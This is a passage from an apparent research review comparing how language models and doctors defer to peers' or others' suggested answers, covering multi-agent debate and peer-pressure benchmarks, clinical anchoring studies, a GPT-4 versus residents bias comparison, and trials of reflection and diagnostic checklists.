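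A dissenting agent may not stop an error. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. In Soffer's experiments, an ally from the same group as the majority made no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, adding an ally from the other group raised agreement with the wrong answer from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent.

These labels don't show how good each peer is. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gave models evidence of whether a human expert or an algorithm was more accurate. The models, which are now old, reported more trust in human experts than in algorithms. But when asked to bet on one of the two after seeing the evidence, they chose the better performer more reliably when it was the algorithm. A model's stated trust is therefore a poor guide to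 whom it will follow.

### Learning which agents are reliable

In a long-running system, an agent could learn from experience whom to believe. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tests this with KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz contest. The model first answers alone. It then sees its own and its peers' answers from earlier rounds, followed by a new question that the peers have already answered. Each peer either backs or opposes the model's answer. The researchers vary the number of peers and how often they agreed with the model in the past, from never to always.

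Past agreement made peers more persuasive. When peers opposed Qwen2.5-14B's correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, the model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time if they had never agreed with it before, and 46.0 per cent if they always had. It also adopted peers' correct answers more often, but the increase was smaller, from 67.1 to 72.5 per cent.

Song and colleagues call this history "trust", but it records the peers' agreement with the model rather than their accuracy. Agreement is a fair substitute for accuracy when the model is usually right, but when the model is often wrong, peers who make the same mistakes look trustworthy. The peers' behaviour on the new question is also unrelated to their history, and each is scripted to be right only about a third of the time, so one would expect listening to them to lower accuracy. To find out whether models can learn who is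 reliable, a tester would have to tell the models the correct answer after each round and let the peers' accuracy carry over to the next question.

### When discussion helps

Scripted peers can't explain themselves or change their minds. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran real debates in which two or three agents read each other's answers and short explanations over five rounds. In some debates, a separate judge chose the final answer. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

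| Debaters | Best single model | Debate | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 66.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama-3.3-70B | 62.9% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Three Qwen3-32B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two Qwen3-32B, one Llama-3.3-70B | 66.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% |

Debate between two agents did not raise scores, but adding a third agent or a judge raised them by several points. On an easier test of common sense, debate raised scores by about a point at most, and debate between two Qwen agents lowered them by almost two points. When the two Qwen agents began that test's questions in disagreement and one was right, they failed to agree on the right answer 81.7 per cent of the time. That figure includes debates that ended in disagreement, so it overstates how often the wrong answer prevailed.

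The gains from three agents need not come from the discussion. If three agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and make separate mistakes, a simple majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that voting does most of the work. In its mathematical model, an agent shifts toward each answer in proportion to how many peers give it. If the peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is, then

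expected chance of being right after a round = chance before it.

Some agents improve and others get worse by the same amount. If all three end up copying one of them, the vote's accuracy falls back to 60 per cent, the same as a single agent's. A debate should therefore be compared with a vote on the same agents' first answers, not just with a single model.

Discussion can beat a vote when something makes correct answers more persuasive than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the argument for voting alongside another proof, which shows that debate improves accuracy if at least one response strongly supports the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that confidence scores make correct answers more persuasive if they track correctness, and that varied first answers help by making it more likely that someone starts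 out right. In experiments, *When Debate Helps* (2026) likewise found larger gains where correct proposals were available at the start. These findings favour agents that pass on their reasons, since a bare "low risk" is equally persuasive whether it is true or false.

An agent is also right to defer to a more accurate one, even though this will sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, the better agent is the right one six times out of seven. The weaker agent should therefore switch unless it has noticed something specific that the other missed.

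## How doctors anchor on what others have said, and how models compare

Doctors often hear someone else's opinion before they see the evidence. A triage nurse types a reason for the visit, a family doctor writes "suspected appendicitis" on a referral letter, and the night team tells the day team what is wrong with each patient. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have studied how such suggestions affect doctors. Some of these studies follow real patients, unlike nearly all the research on models.

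### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath, which can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse filled in a field called "Patient Visit Reason" from what the patient reported. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits, about 4 per cent. In the rest, it might read only "shortness of breath".

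The table compares the two groups after adjusting for age, vital signs, medical history and other differences. It also compares visits to the same doctor, so a few cautious or careless doctors can't account for the gaps.

| | Entry mentions heart failure | Entry does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
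| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The case for anchoring depends on the last row. Of the 1,124 patients who had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, 43 (3.8 per cent) had the heart failure entry, which is close to the entry's share of all visits. The entry therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1 for a clot, yet doctors tested about a third less often when it was present. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, the doctors would have been right to test less, but fewer of those patients would then have had a clot diagnosed.

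That ratio is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more. Patients with the heart failure entry could therefore have a risk a fifth lower, which would be enough to justify skipping the test in borderline cases. Before adjustment, these patients were also less likely to have a fast pulse (13.7 against 21.2 per cent) or low oxygen, and the records did not include everything a doctor would notice, such as swelling in both legs.

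The delay in diagnosis involves very few people. Emergency doctors found 2 of the 43 clots during the visit when the entry mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 when it didn't. At the second rate they would have found about nine of the 43, or roughly seven more. Some of the clots found later may have formed after the visit. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

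They also can't show whose words had the effect. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart again" may have told the doctor the same thing. A doctor swayed by the nurse's account would resemble a chatbot deferring to a third party, while one swayed by the patient directly would resemble a chatbot being sycophantic to its user.

The word "anchoring" is open to dispute. Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to two critics, that earlier research had concentrated on numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful. A triage entry is relevant information from a trained person, unlike the random numbers that *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* gives as examples of anchors, so giving it too much weight is closer to deference than to anchoring.

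### A patient who quotes his family doctor

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled experiment that closely resembles a chatbot reading a quoted opinion. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 156 medical students each assessed a mannequin that simulated a heart attack and answered questions in a remote operator's voice. The patient said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness, and that the doctor had sent him in. Depending on the group, the family doctor had called it an emergency, a heart attack or a lung clot. The rest of the script was the same.

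When the family doctor gave no diagnosis, 92 per cent of the students recognised the heart attack. Of those given the wrong diagnosis, 27 per cent did and 60 per cent answered "lung clot". Meyer and colleagues repeated the two main conditions with 44 physicians, and the wrong diagnosis lowered the share who were right from 95 to 65 per cent. They stopped that part early because the result had crossed a preset boundary, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect. Most of the physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis would also have caught the mistake soon afterwards, since 21 of the 23 either named the heart attack or ordered the heart tracing that would reveal it. Only 54 per cent of the students did either.

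The family doctor had only spoken to the patient by phone, whereas the participants could examine him and order tests. Like the brother who hears the user's message read aloud, the doctor had no facts the participants couldn't get for themselves. He had more training than the students, so they had some reason to listen to him. But his guess over the phone was weak evidence and should not have outweighed what they could find at the bedside.

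The suggestion seems to have worked partly by narrowing what the students looked for. Those who heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute but asked no more questions than the control group. They also hardly tested the suggestion, asking a median of one question about the symptoms or risk factors of a clot. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to get the answer right, but knowing from the textbook that these features point to a heart attack did not make students more likely to ask about them. Even a correct suggestion narrowed the search, as students who heard "heart attack" asked a median of five questions instead of seven.

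A written version of the experiment had a different result. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave interns six referral letters, two with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct one and two with a wrong one. The 39 interns in the analysis scored 46 per cent with no suggestion, 57 per cent with a correct one and 51 per cent with a wrong one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The interns did list fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one. They listed an average of 1.85 with no suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. They wrote these lists only after diagnosing all six cases, so the lists may not match what they considered at the time.

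Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors resist a wrong suggestion because they reason more deliberately. That doesn't fit well with Meyer's students, who had even less experience but followed the suggestion more than the physicians did. A more likely explanation is that the letters already contained all the findings, so an intern who had settled on the wrong diagnosis could still see the contrary evidence, whereas a student at the bedside had to ask for it. If that is right, a chatbot that has to question the user is more likely to be misled by a quoted diagnosis than one that receives the whole case at once. Most tests of models use complete cases, so they may understate the problem.

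Other experiments also found little effect. *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency anaesthetic scenario in medical officers* found that a misleading handover made no difference to how quickly doctors reached the correct diagnosis. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, found no clear and consistent effect of early suggestions on how physicians reasoned. The physicians' confidence in their own first diagnosis mattered more. When they were highly confident in it, they looked for less information, judged new findings in its favour and changed their minds less often.

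Doctors may give less weight than they should to the track record behind a suggestion. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) asked 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) to judge diagnoses suggested for eight cases. Half saw four correct suggestions and then four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected a run of good suggestions to make residents more trusting, but the two groups' scores were the same. Several models in the group experiments described earlier did react to other agents' records, sometimes far too strongly.

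### Seeing the signs that fit

A suggested diagnosis can also change which signs a doctor reports. In Norman, Brooks and colleagues' *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (1992), expert and novice radiologists read chest films with an attached clinical history. For films that were hard to read, the researchers invented a history that pointed either to bronchiolitis (a lung infection) or to a healthy patient. The history changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and the features they reported on the film.

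LeBlanc (2000), in *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, used photographs of patients and heart tracings to study how this happens. Suggesting a diagnosis substantially affected which signs people reported and how they read ambiguous ones. Making the suggestion more or less credible had a large effect on the final diagnosis but little further effect on the signs they reported. When she later suggested a competing diagnosis, people did not reinterpret what they had seen. *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) also examined how a diagnostic hypothesis influences the way people interpret clinical signs. In a further experiment by LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues, telling students that a heart tracing showed one of three named conditions, instead of one of ten, didn't weaken the suggestion's effect on the features they reported.

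A suggestion can sway people even when nobody states it as an opinion. *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006) reports that in a 2001 study by LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks, just asking students and residents to rate how plausible a diagnosis was shifted their acceptance of it by 20 to 70 per cent. Hannah and Brooks found a smaller effect using clear drawings of imaginary animals and an explicit rule for classifying them. Before each drawing, the experimenter asked a question such as "How likely is it that this item is a ramus?" Among the most affected participants, naming the wrong species raised the share of answers that chose it from about 21 to 34 per cent. Hu and Qu's small models also followed answers that had no speaker attached.

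A correct suggestion can help doctors notice signs they would otherwise miss. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, experts and students often missed the key feature in a photograph of a patient's head and shoulders. They reported more of these features when the experimenters suggested the correct diagnosis, and the researchers attribute this to better detection rather than a greater willingness to report features.

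A doctor goes wrong when he treats a sign as independent evidence for the suggestion that led him to see it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease has a 20 per cent chance before anyone looks at the film. The history has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the chance to about 43 per cent. The film shows a smudge that is equally common with and without the disease, so the chance should stay at 43 per cent. But a radiologist who has read the history sees the smudge as a definite sign with a likelihood ratio of 4, and puts the chance at 75 per cent. He has counted the history twice, because it also influenced how he read the film.

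Models may make the same mistake when they write out their reasoning. In Joswin and colleagues' example of the newborn, Qwen3 reinterpreted the caramel smell to fit the physician's hint, so its reasoning would look to a reader like independent support for the physician.

### Diagnoses that harden as they are passed on

An emergency doctor might write "probably heart failure, clot not excluded". The ward team receives only "heart failure" and starts treatment, so the next doctor finds both a diagnosis and a treatment in the chart. The treatment seems to confirm the diagnosis, even though both come from the same first guess. Doctors call this diagnosis momentum. The review *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* describes the move to a ward as a transfer of diagnostic reasoning as well as of the patient, and several studies of that transition report failures to pass on uncertainty.

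Most of the evidence that labels gain weight in this way comes from reviews of cases that went wrong. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* analysed 30 emergency cases and found anchoring in 16, diagnosis momentum and premature closure in 10 each, and triage cueing (in which the triage decision steers later thinking) in 8. When the reviewers put the biases in each case in order, anchoring and triage cueing tended to come first or second, and premature closure and diagnosis momentum around fourth. This order is expected if an early label gains weight as others repeat it.

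The best-known review of this kind is Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). It covers 100 errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 per cent of the errors and system failures, such as poor procedures or communication, to 65 per cent; many involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. But a doctor can also settle too early on her own diagnosis, so this ranking doesn't show how often someone else's words misled the doctor.

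Both reviews are open to a more basic doubt, because the reviewers knew that the diagnosis had been wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor's diagnostic work and pick out the biases from a list. The outcome implied that the doctor had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the doctor seemed right and 3.45 when the doctor seemed wrong. Their agreement about which biases were present was close to chance, between 0.000 and 0.044 for each bias on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

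Counts such as "anchoring in 16 of 30 cases" are therefore nearly useless as measures of how often anchoring causes errors. The biases may still be real, and the objection hardly affects the results of Ly and colleagues, who counted tests, or Meyer and colleagues, who compared diagnoses between randomly assigned groups, because neither team had to infer what doctors were thinking. Norman and his co-authors (2016) reviewed the literature and similarly concluded that experimenters can induce biases, but that it is not well established how much those biases contribute to real diagnostic errors.

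Anyone who grades a model's answers faces Zwaan's problem too. A grader who knows that the partner was wrong will readily see deference in a reply that mentions stress, but may not see it in the same reply when the partner was right. Testers should therefore hide from graders which prompt each answer came from.

Ly's figures also offer some evidence against permanent hardening. Emergency department doctors found fewer clots when the entry mentioned heart failure, but by 30 days the rates were nearly equal for patients with and without that mention, so somebody must have considered a clot despite the label. It is unclear how long that took for each patient, and the count would miss any patient who died of an undiagnosed clot. Researchers could measure hardening directly by passing an uncertain diagnosis through four or five doctors in turn and asking each to estimate its probability before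 writing the next note.

### ChatGPT and 265 residents

In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same written cases and instructions that 265 Dutch medical residents had received in five published experiments. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses by the residents and the models, without and with the misleading material.

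| Misleading material | Residents | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting clue at the start of the case | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% | 50% → 33% |
| Distracting clue at the end of the case | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% | 50% → 33% |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% | 67% → 67% |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% | 63% → 50% |
| Earlier case that looked similar | 55% → 39% | 75% → 75% | 25% → 25% |
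| Wikipedia page on a similar disease | 70% → 56% | 50% → 50% | not tested |

Schmidt and colleagues report that misleading material inside the case (the first four rows) lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for residents, 21 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-3.5, though the paper prints these figures as percentages. Misleading material placed before the case (the last two rows) lowered residents' accuracy by an average of 15 points but did not lower the models' average accuracy.

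Much of the difference between GPT-4 and the residents comes from the distracting clues. In one case, a patient with stomach cancer also smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. Some residents diagnosed an ulcer, and GPT-4 made the same kind of error. But such details do make an ulcer more likely, so a perfect reasoner would also have considered it more likely. The fall in accuracy therefore combines bias with proper use of misleading evidence. The disruptive patients are a cleaner test because their rude or distrustful behaviour wasn't meant to point to any disease. In those cases, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 17 and 13 points, while the residents' fell by 10 each time.

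The published significance tests don't establish whether GPT-4 was more sensitive than the residents. The tests, which anyone can reproduce from the table, compare levels of accuracy rather than how far accuracy fell. A model that was equally biased could therefore still produce a significant result by being better or worse at diagnosis. The tests also count as many ChatGPT answers as there were residents, but the sample is really limited by the number of cases, which is 42 across all five experiments.

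### How the model met the earlier case

The residents had just worked on the earlier cases and might remember them too readily, while for ChatGPT those cases were only text. In one experiment, ChatGPT was told to rate the likelihood of a given diagnosis in two cases and then diagnose eight new ones, some of which resembled the first two. In the other, it was told to judge a Wikipedia entry on Q fever or Legionnaires' disease, supplied as a link, before diagnosing four cases. If GPT-4 read little of the linked page, it was exposed to less of the entry than residents who had read it through.

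So, at least in the experiment with two earlier cases, the model had the misleading text but treated it as being about other patients. Schmidt and colleagues tried to draw its attention to that text by asking it to keep the earlier task in mind, and then by asking whether the new cases resembled the old ones, but its diagnoses stayed the same. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT is open to bias only when the misleading information seems to be part of the case.

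A quoted opinion usually seems to be part of the case. "My partner thinks it's only stress" is about this patient's breathlessness, as is the relative's remark in the ChatGPT Health prompts or "anxiety-related" in an old hospital note. On Schmidt's account, these remarks are the most likely to affect a model, even though earlier cases don't affect it. A story about a colleague who was off work with stress should have much less effect.

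This prediction goes beyond what the experiment tested, because none of the misleading material was another person's opinion about the diagnosis. The line between text inside and outside a case is also probably less clear than the prediction implies. In Weng and colleagues' group experiments, the other agents' answers to earlier questions changed how models treated the next question. Text from outside a case can therefore matter when it gives information about a speaker inside it.

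Three versions of the breathlessness message would test the prediction. In the first, the user's partner thinks stress is causing her breathlessness. In the second, the partner had similar breathlessness last spring, and his doctor attributed it to stress. In the third, the user asks about his illness first and describes her own only after the model answers. If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the first version should affect the model's answer about her breathlessness most, and the third should hardly affect it.

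### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Both doctors and models respond to an early suggestion, but an early suggestion does not always have more influence than a late one. In Schmidt's experiments, a distracting clue at the start of a case lowered GPT-4's score by 9 points more than one at the end, and residents' scores by 5 points more. Yet five models in the attribution study described earlier followed an authority's wrong claim more when it came at the end of the prompt. For models, the content of a suggestion may matter more than its position.

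The finding that doctors search less widely after hearing what others have said applies better to models. Meyer's students asked too little about the pain, and Staal's interns listed fewer diagnoses. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 likewise tended to repeat the physician's list. A tester can check a model for this narrowing by counting the alternatives it lists and the questions it asks, even when its final answer is right.

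Models do not share doctors' fatigue or time pressure. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room saves effort by accepting the triage nurse's label, and *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking study of residents, raises the possibility that refuting a wrong suggestion takes more mental work than agreeing with a correct one. A model may have a tight limit on how much it can write before answering, but a developer sets that limit and can change it.

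Rank and fear of offending are harder to compare between doctors and models. A junior doctor who contradicts a consultant may face consequences later, and one who contradicts a colleague may find it awkward to keep working with her. A model faces neither risk, but several models still gave a physician's opinion far more weight than a student's. They could have learned this from text written by people, or from training that rewards tact. Advice to "speak up" might help a nervous junior doctor, but it has no obvious counterpart for a model, even though the behaviour is similar.

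Doctors and models differ most in memory. The residents could not set aside the case they had just seen, and LeBlanc's participants did not relabel signs they had already identified. Nor can a doctor who has read a triage note assess the patient as if they hadn't. A model starts each new conversation without the last one, unless its developer has given it a memory feature. The same model can read the breathlessness message with the partner's opinion and then again without it, and the first reading will not affect the second.

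Schmidt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and told them to give diagnoses without explanations. Current models can reason at length before answering. This reduced the influence of a misleading clinician on some of the models that Lopez and colleagues tested, but it is unclear whether it would also reduce the effect of a distracting clue. The 42 cases are not publicly available, so rerunning the test would require the researchers' help, but the answers are also less likely to be in newer models' training data.

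## What reduced anchoring in medicine and what did not

Researchers have tried to reduce diagnostic errors by having doctors list the evidence, consult a checklist, study the diseases more closely or watch for their own biases. Most of these trials target availability bias, which is favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, often after a recent case that looked similar. Very few involve another person's opinion. Whether the diagnosis comes from memory or from someone else, the doctor has it in mind before weighing the findings, so a remedy for availability bias may also work against a quoted opinion, but this is largely untested. Nearly all the trials used written or simulated cases.

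### Listing the evidence for and against

In deliberate reflection, a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind returns to the case and writes down:

1. the findings that support this diagnosis, the findings that count against it, and the findings she would expect if it were right but which are absent
2. the other plausible diagnoses, with the same three lists for each
3. how likely each diagnosis now looks, and whether she should change her mind

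A doctor who starts from the partner's theory that stress is the cause might count poor sleep and a racing heart in its favour. The week of steady worsening counts against it, and the earlier panic attacks she would expect with stress are absent. When she does the same for a clot in the lung, the racing heart supports that diagnosis too, so it is a poor reason to prefer stress.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and others tested the method on 36 medical residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses, and the residents finally diagnosed those four again using reflection. The table shows average scores out of 4.

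| | Second-year residents | First-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases, first impression | 2.19 | 1.42 |
| Look-alike cases, first impression | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| Look-alike cases, after reflection | 2.03 | 2.31 |

The earlier cases seem to have misled the second-year residents, who did worse on the look-alikes, while the first-year residents did better. Reflection raised both groups' scores, by the equivalent of 12 and 7 percentage points. Since it also helped residents who showed no sign of bias, it may improve diagnosis in general rather than correct this particular error.

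The trial had no group that looked at the cases again without the lists, so a second look might account for some of the gain, though probably not much. When Sandra Monteiro and her co-authors let residents revise any diagnosis, the residents changed only 8 per cent of their wrong ones. The Wikipedia experiment described earlier, *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, used the same sequence, with 38 residents diagnosing cases quickly and then reflecting on them.

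Medical students have gained less from reflection. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested a short and a long version of reflection on 186 students, and neither made their diagnoses more accurate than first impressions. This is probably because reflection only reorganises what a person already knows. In an earlier experiment, careful analysis helped residents with complex cases but helped students only with simple ones. Even residents don't always benefit. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* cites an experiment on dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct errors caused by availability bias.

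The extra time reflection takes probably isn't why it works. In three experiments, doctors or students told to be careful and thorough were no more accurate than those told to go as fast as they could. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that 117 residents took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach a wrong one. Harder cases take longer, so this doesn't mean speed improves accuracy. The same study tried to induce availability bias with Mamede's method and found no significant effect, which suggests that the bias occurs less reliably than the 2010 trial implied.

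Reflection also takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) describes an editorial on the Rotterdam trial in which Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time. They argued that doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and that nobody had shown how doctors could tell when they needed it.

### Learning what separates similar diseases

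Reflection helps doctors while they are working on a case. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested whether training could protect them from availability bias a week later, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. They recruited 91 second-year residents from eight teaching hospitals in Brazil and randomly assigned them to study either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice.

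The training took two hours. For each written case, the residents made the lists used in deliberate reflection. They underlined findings that several diagnoses shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and wrote down which findings would best distinguish the diagnoses. They then compared their work with tables that four experts had filled in and marked the distinguishing findings they had missed.

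A week later, the residents rated the diagnoses given for five cases and then diagnosed a new set, in what looked like two unrelated studies. One of the five was a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. Three of the new cases looked like the bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but all six were other diseases. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

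| | After a misleading look-alike | No misleading look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Resident had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Resident had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Mamede and colleagues emphasise the left-hand column, where studying the right diseases raised accuracy by 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5 to 27). Residents who had studied the other group of diseases named the misleading disease in 20 per cent of these cases, compared with 10 per cent for those who had studied the right ones. The researchers conclude that the training had immunised residents against the bias.

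The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly because of how the paper labels the groups. It calls residents "immunised" if they had studied the diseases that the misleading case resembled. On the other three cases, therefore, the "non-immunised" residents had studied the relevant diseases. The table above groups results by what the residents had studied, and shows that studying the relevant diseases also raised scores by 5 points where there was no misleading case.

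If the training protected against bias in particular, it should have helped much more after a misleading case than without one. The two gains differ by 11 points. The paper's comparison of immunised and non-immunised residents across all six cases tests this difference and gives a p-value of 0.17, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in six if there were no real difference. The evidence that the training helped overall is stronger, with a p-value of 0.02. The trial therefore gives good evidence that two hours of comparing similar diseases made residents better at diagnosing them a week later, but only weak evidence that it gave special protection against bias.

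The benefit was also specific to one complaint, since studying jaundice did not help with diarrhoea. A hospital would need a separate exercise for each common complaint. It would probably also need to repeat the sessions, because the researchers did not test whether the effect lasts beyond a week.

### Suggesting diagnoses before the doctor has one

A long list of suggested diagnoses may improve accuracy, although a single early suggestion can mislead, as it did when a patient quoted his family doctor's wrong diagnosis to medical students. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, randomly divided 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England into three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs asked for information by phone, and a researcher displayed the answers on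 their screens. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For instance, one patient with a clot in the lung could easily have seemed to have a chest infection.

GPs in the early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before they asked their first question. The researchers had produced the lists by entering the patient's background and main complaint into diagnostic software, and two GPs had checked them. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. GPs in the late group gave their own diagnosis first. They then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their diagnosis. The control group saw no list.

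The early group was right in 69 per cent of cases, the late group in 65 and the control group in 63. The early list multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.31 (95 per cent interval 1.03 to 1.66), or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The late list's odds ratio was 1.10, which could easily be chance. The trial compared each list with no list, and the 4-point gap between the early and late groups could also be chance, so it does not establish that early lists are better than late ones.

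Kostopoulou and colleagues expected late advice to have less effect because a doctor's first ideas determine what she asks and how she interprets the answers. But they detected no difference between the groups in how many questions GPs asked or how long they took. The early list may instead have changed how GPs interpreted the answers. The list also differed from a quoted opinion because nobody had endorsed any one of its 17 diagnoses.

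The correct diagnosis was always on the list, which no real system can guarantee. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, later tested a working prototype in conditions closer to ordinary practice. The 34 GPs used it alongside their usual record software, but the patients were actors.

### Lists of diagnoses and lists of thinking steps

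Ely, Graber and Croskerry proposed that doctors use checklists for diagnosis, as pilots do before every take-off. One of their checklists reminds doctors of good habits of thought and works for any patient. Another lists the diagnoses that could explain a particular symptom, so it is useful only for patients with that symptom.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested both ideas on 90 medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six breathless patients, all played by the same actor on video, and could order up to 30 tests. One group only had to give a diagnosis. A second had to list and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest got the same instruction and a list of 17 diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six cases. The researchers warned them that the right answer might not be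 on the list.

| Condition | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No help | 49% |
| Instruction to list and rank diagnoses | 53% |
| List that contains the right diagnosis | 75% |
| List that lacks the right diagnosis | 43% |

Telling students to consider alternatives made little difference. Their own lists included the right diagnosis 69 per cent of the time, but they chose it as their final answer only 53 per cent of the time. Giving students a printed list that included the right diagnosis helped a great deal.

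The 6-point loss from an incomplete list could be chance, but even taken at face value it leaves plenty of room for a useful checklist. If the right diagnosis is on the list in a share *q* of cases, students with a list do better than students without help when

0.75 × *q* + 0.43 × (1 − *q*) > 0.49,

which is true once *q* is above about 0.19. A reasonable list of causes of breathlessness should pass that easily. The patients who lose out are those with rare diseases, because rare diseases are the ones most likely to be missing.

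The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes two studies that directly compared the two types of checklist. Shimizu and colleagues found that a list of diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy in difficult cases, while a general checklist with items such as "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" did not. In easy cases, using a checklist lowered accuracy. Sibbald and colleagues found that neither a checklist of features to look for in heart tracings nor one about bias significantly improved how well people read them, although feature checklists had reduced errors in several of Sibbald's earlier studies. AHRQ concludes that checklists with medical content look more promising but that the evidence is thin.

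A checklist of thinking steps may help briefly. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, students who used one scored higher than a control group in the first half of a script concordance test. They did not score higher in the second half, where the median scores were 9.58 and 9.81. The researchers suspect that the time and effort the checklist took cancelled out its benefit.

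A trial at the University of Iowa tested checklists of diagnoses with real patients. Seven doctors worked as usual with 47 patients. Another seven examined 53 patients and then read aloud a checklist for the main complaint, usually in front of the patient. Reading it took 80 seconds on average. A month later, the researchers used records and phone calls to check whether each diagnosis had been right.

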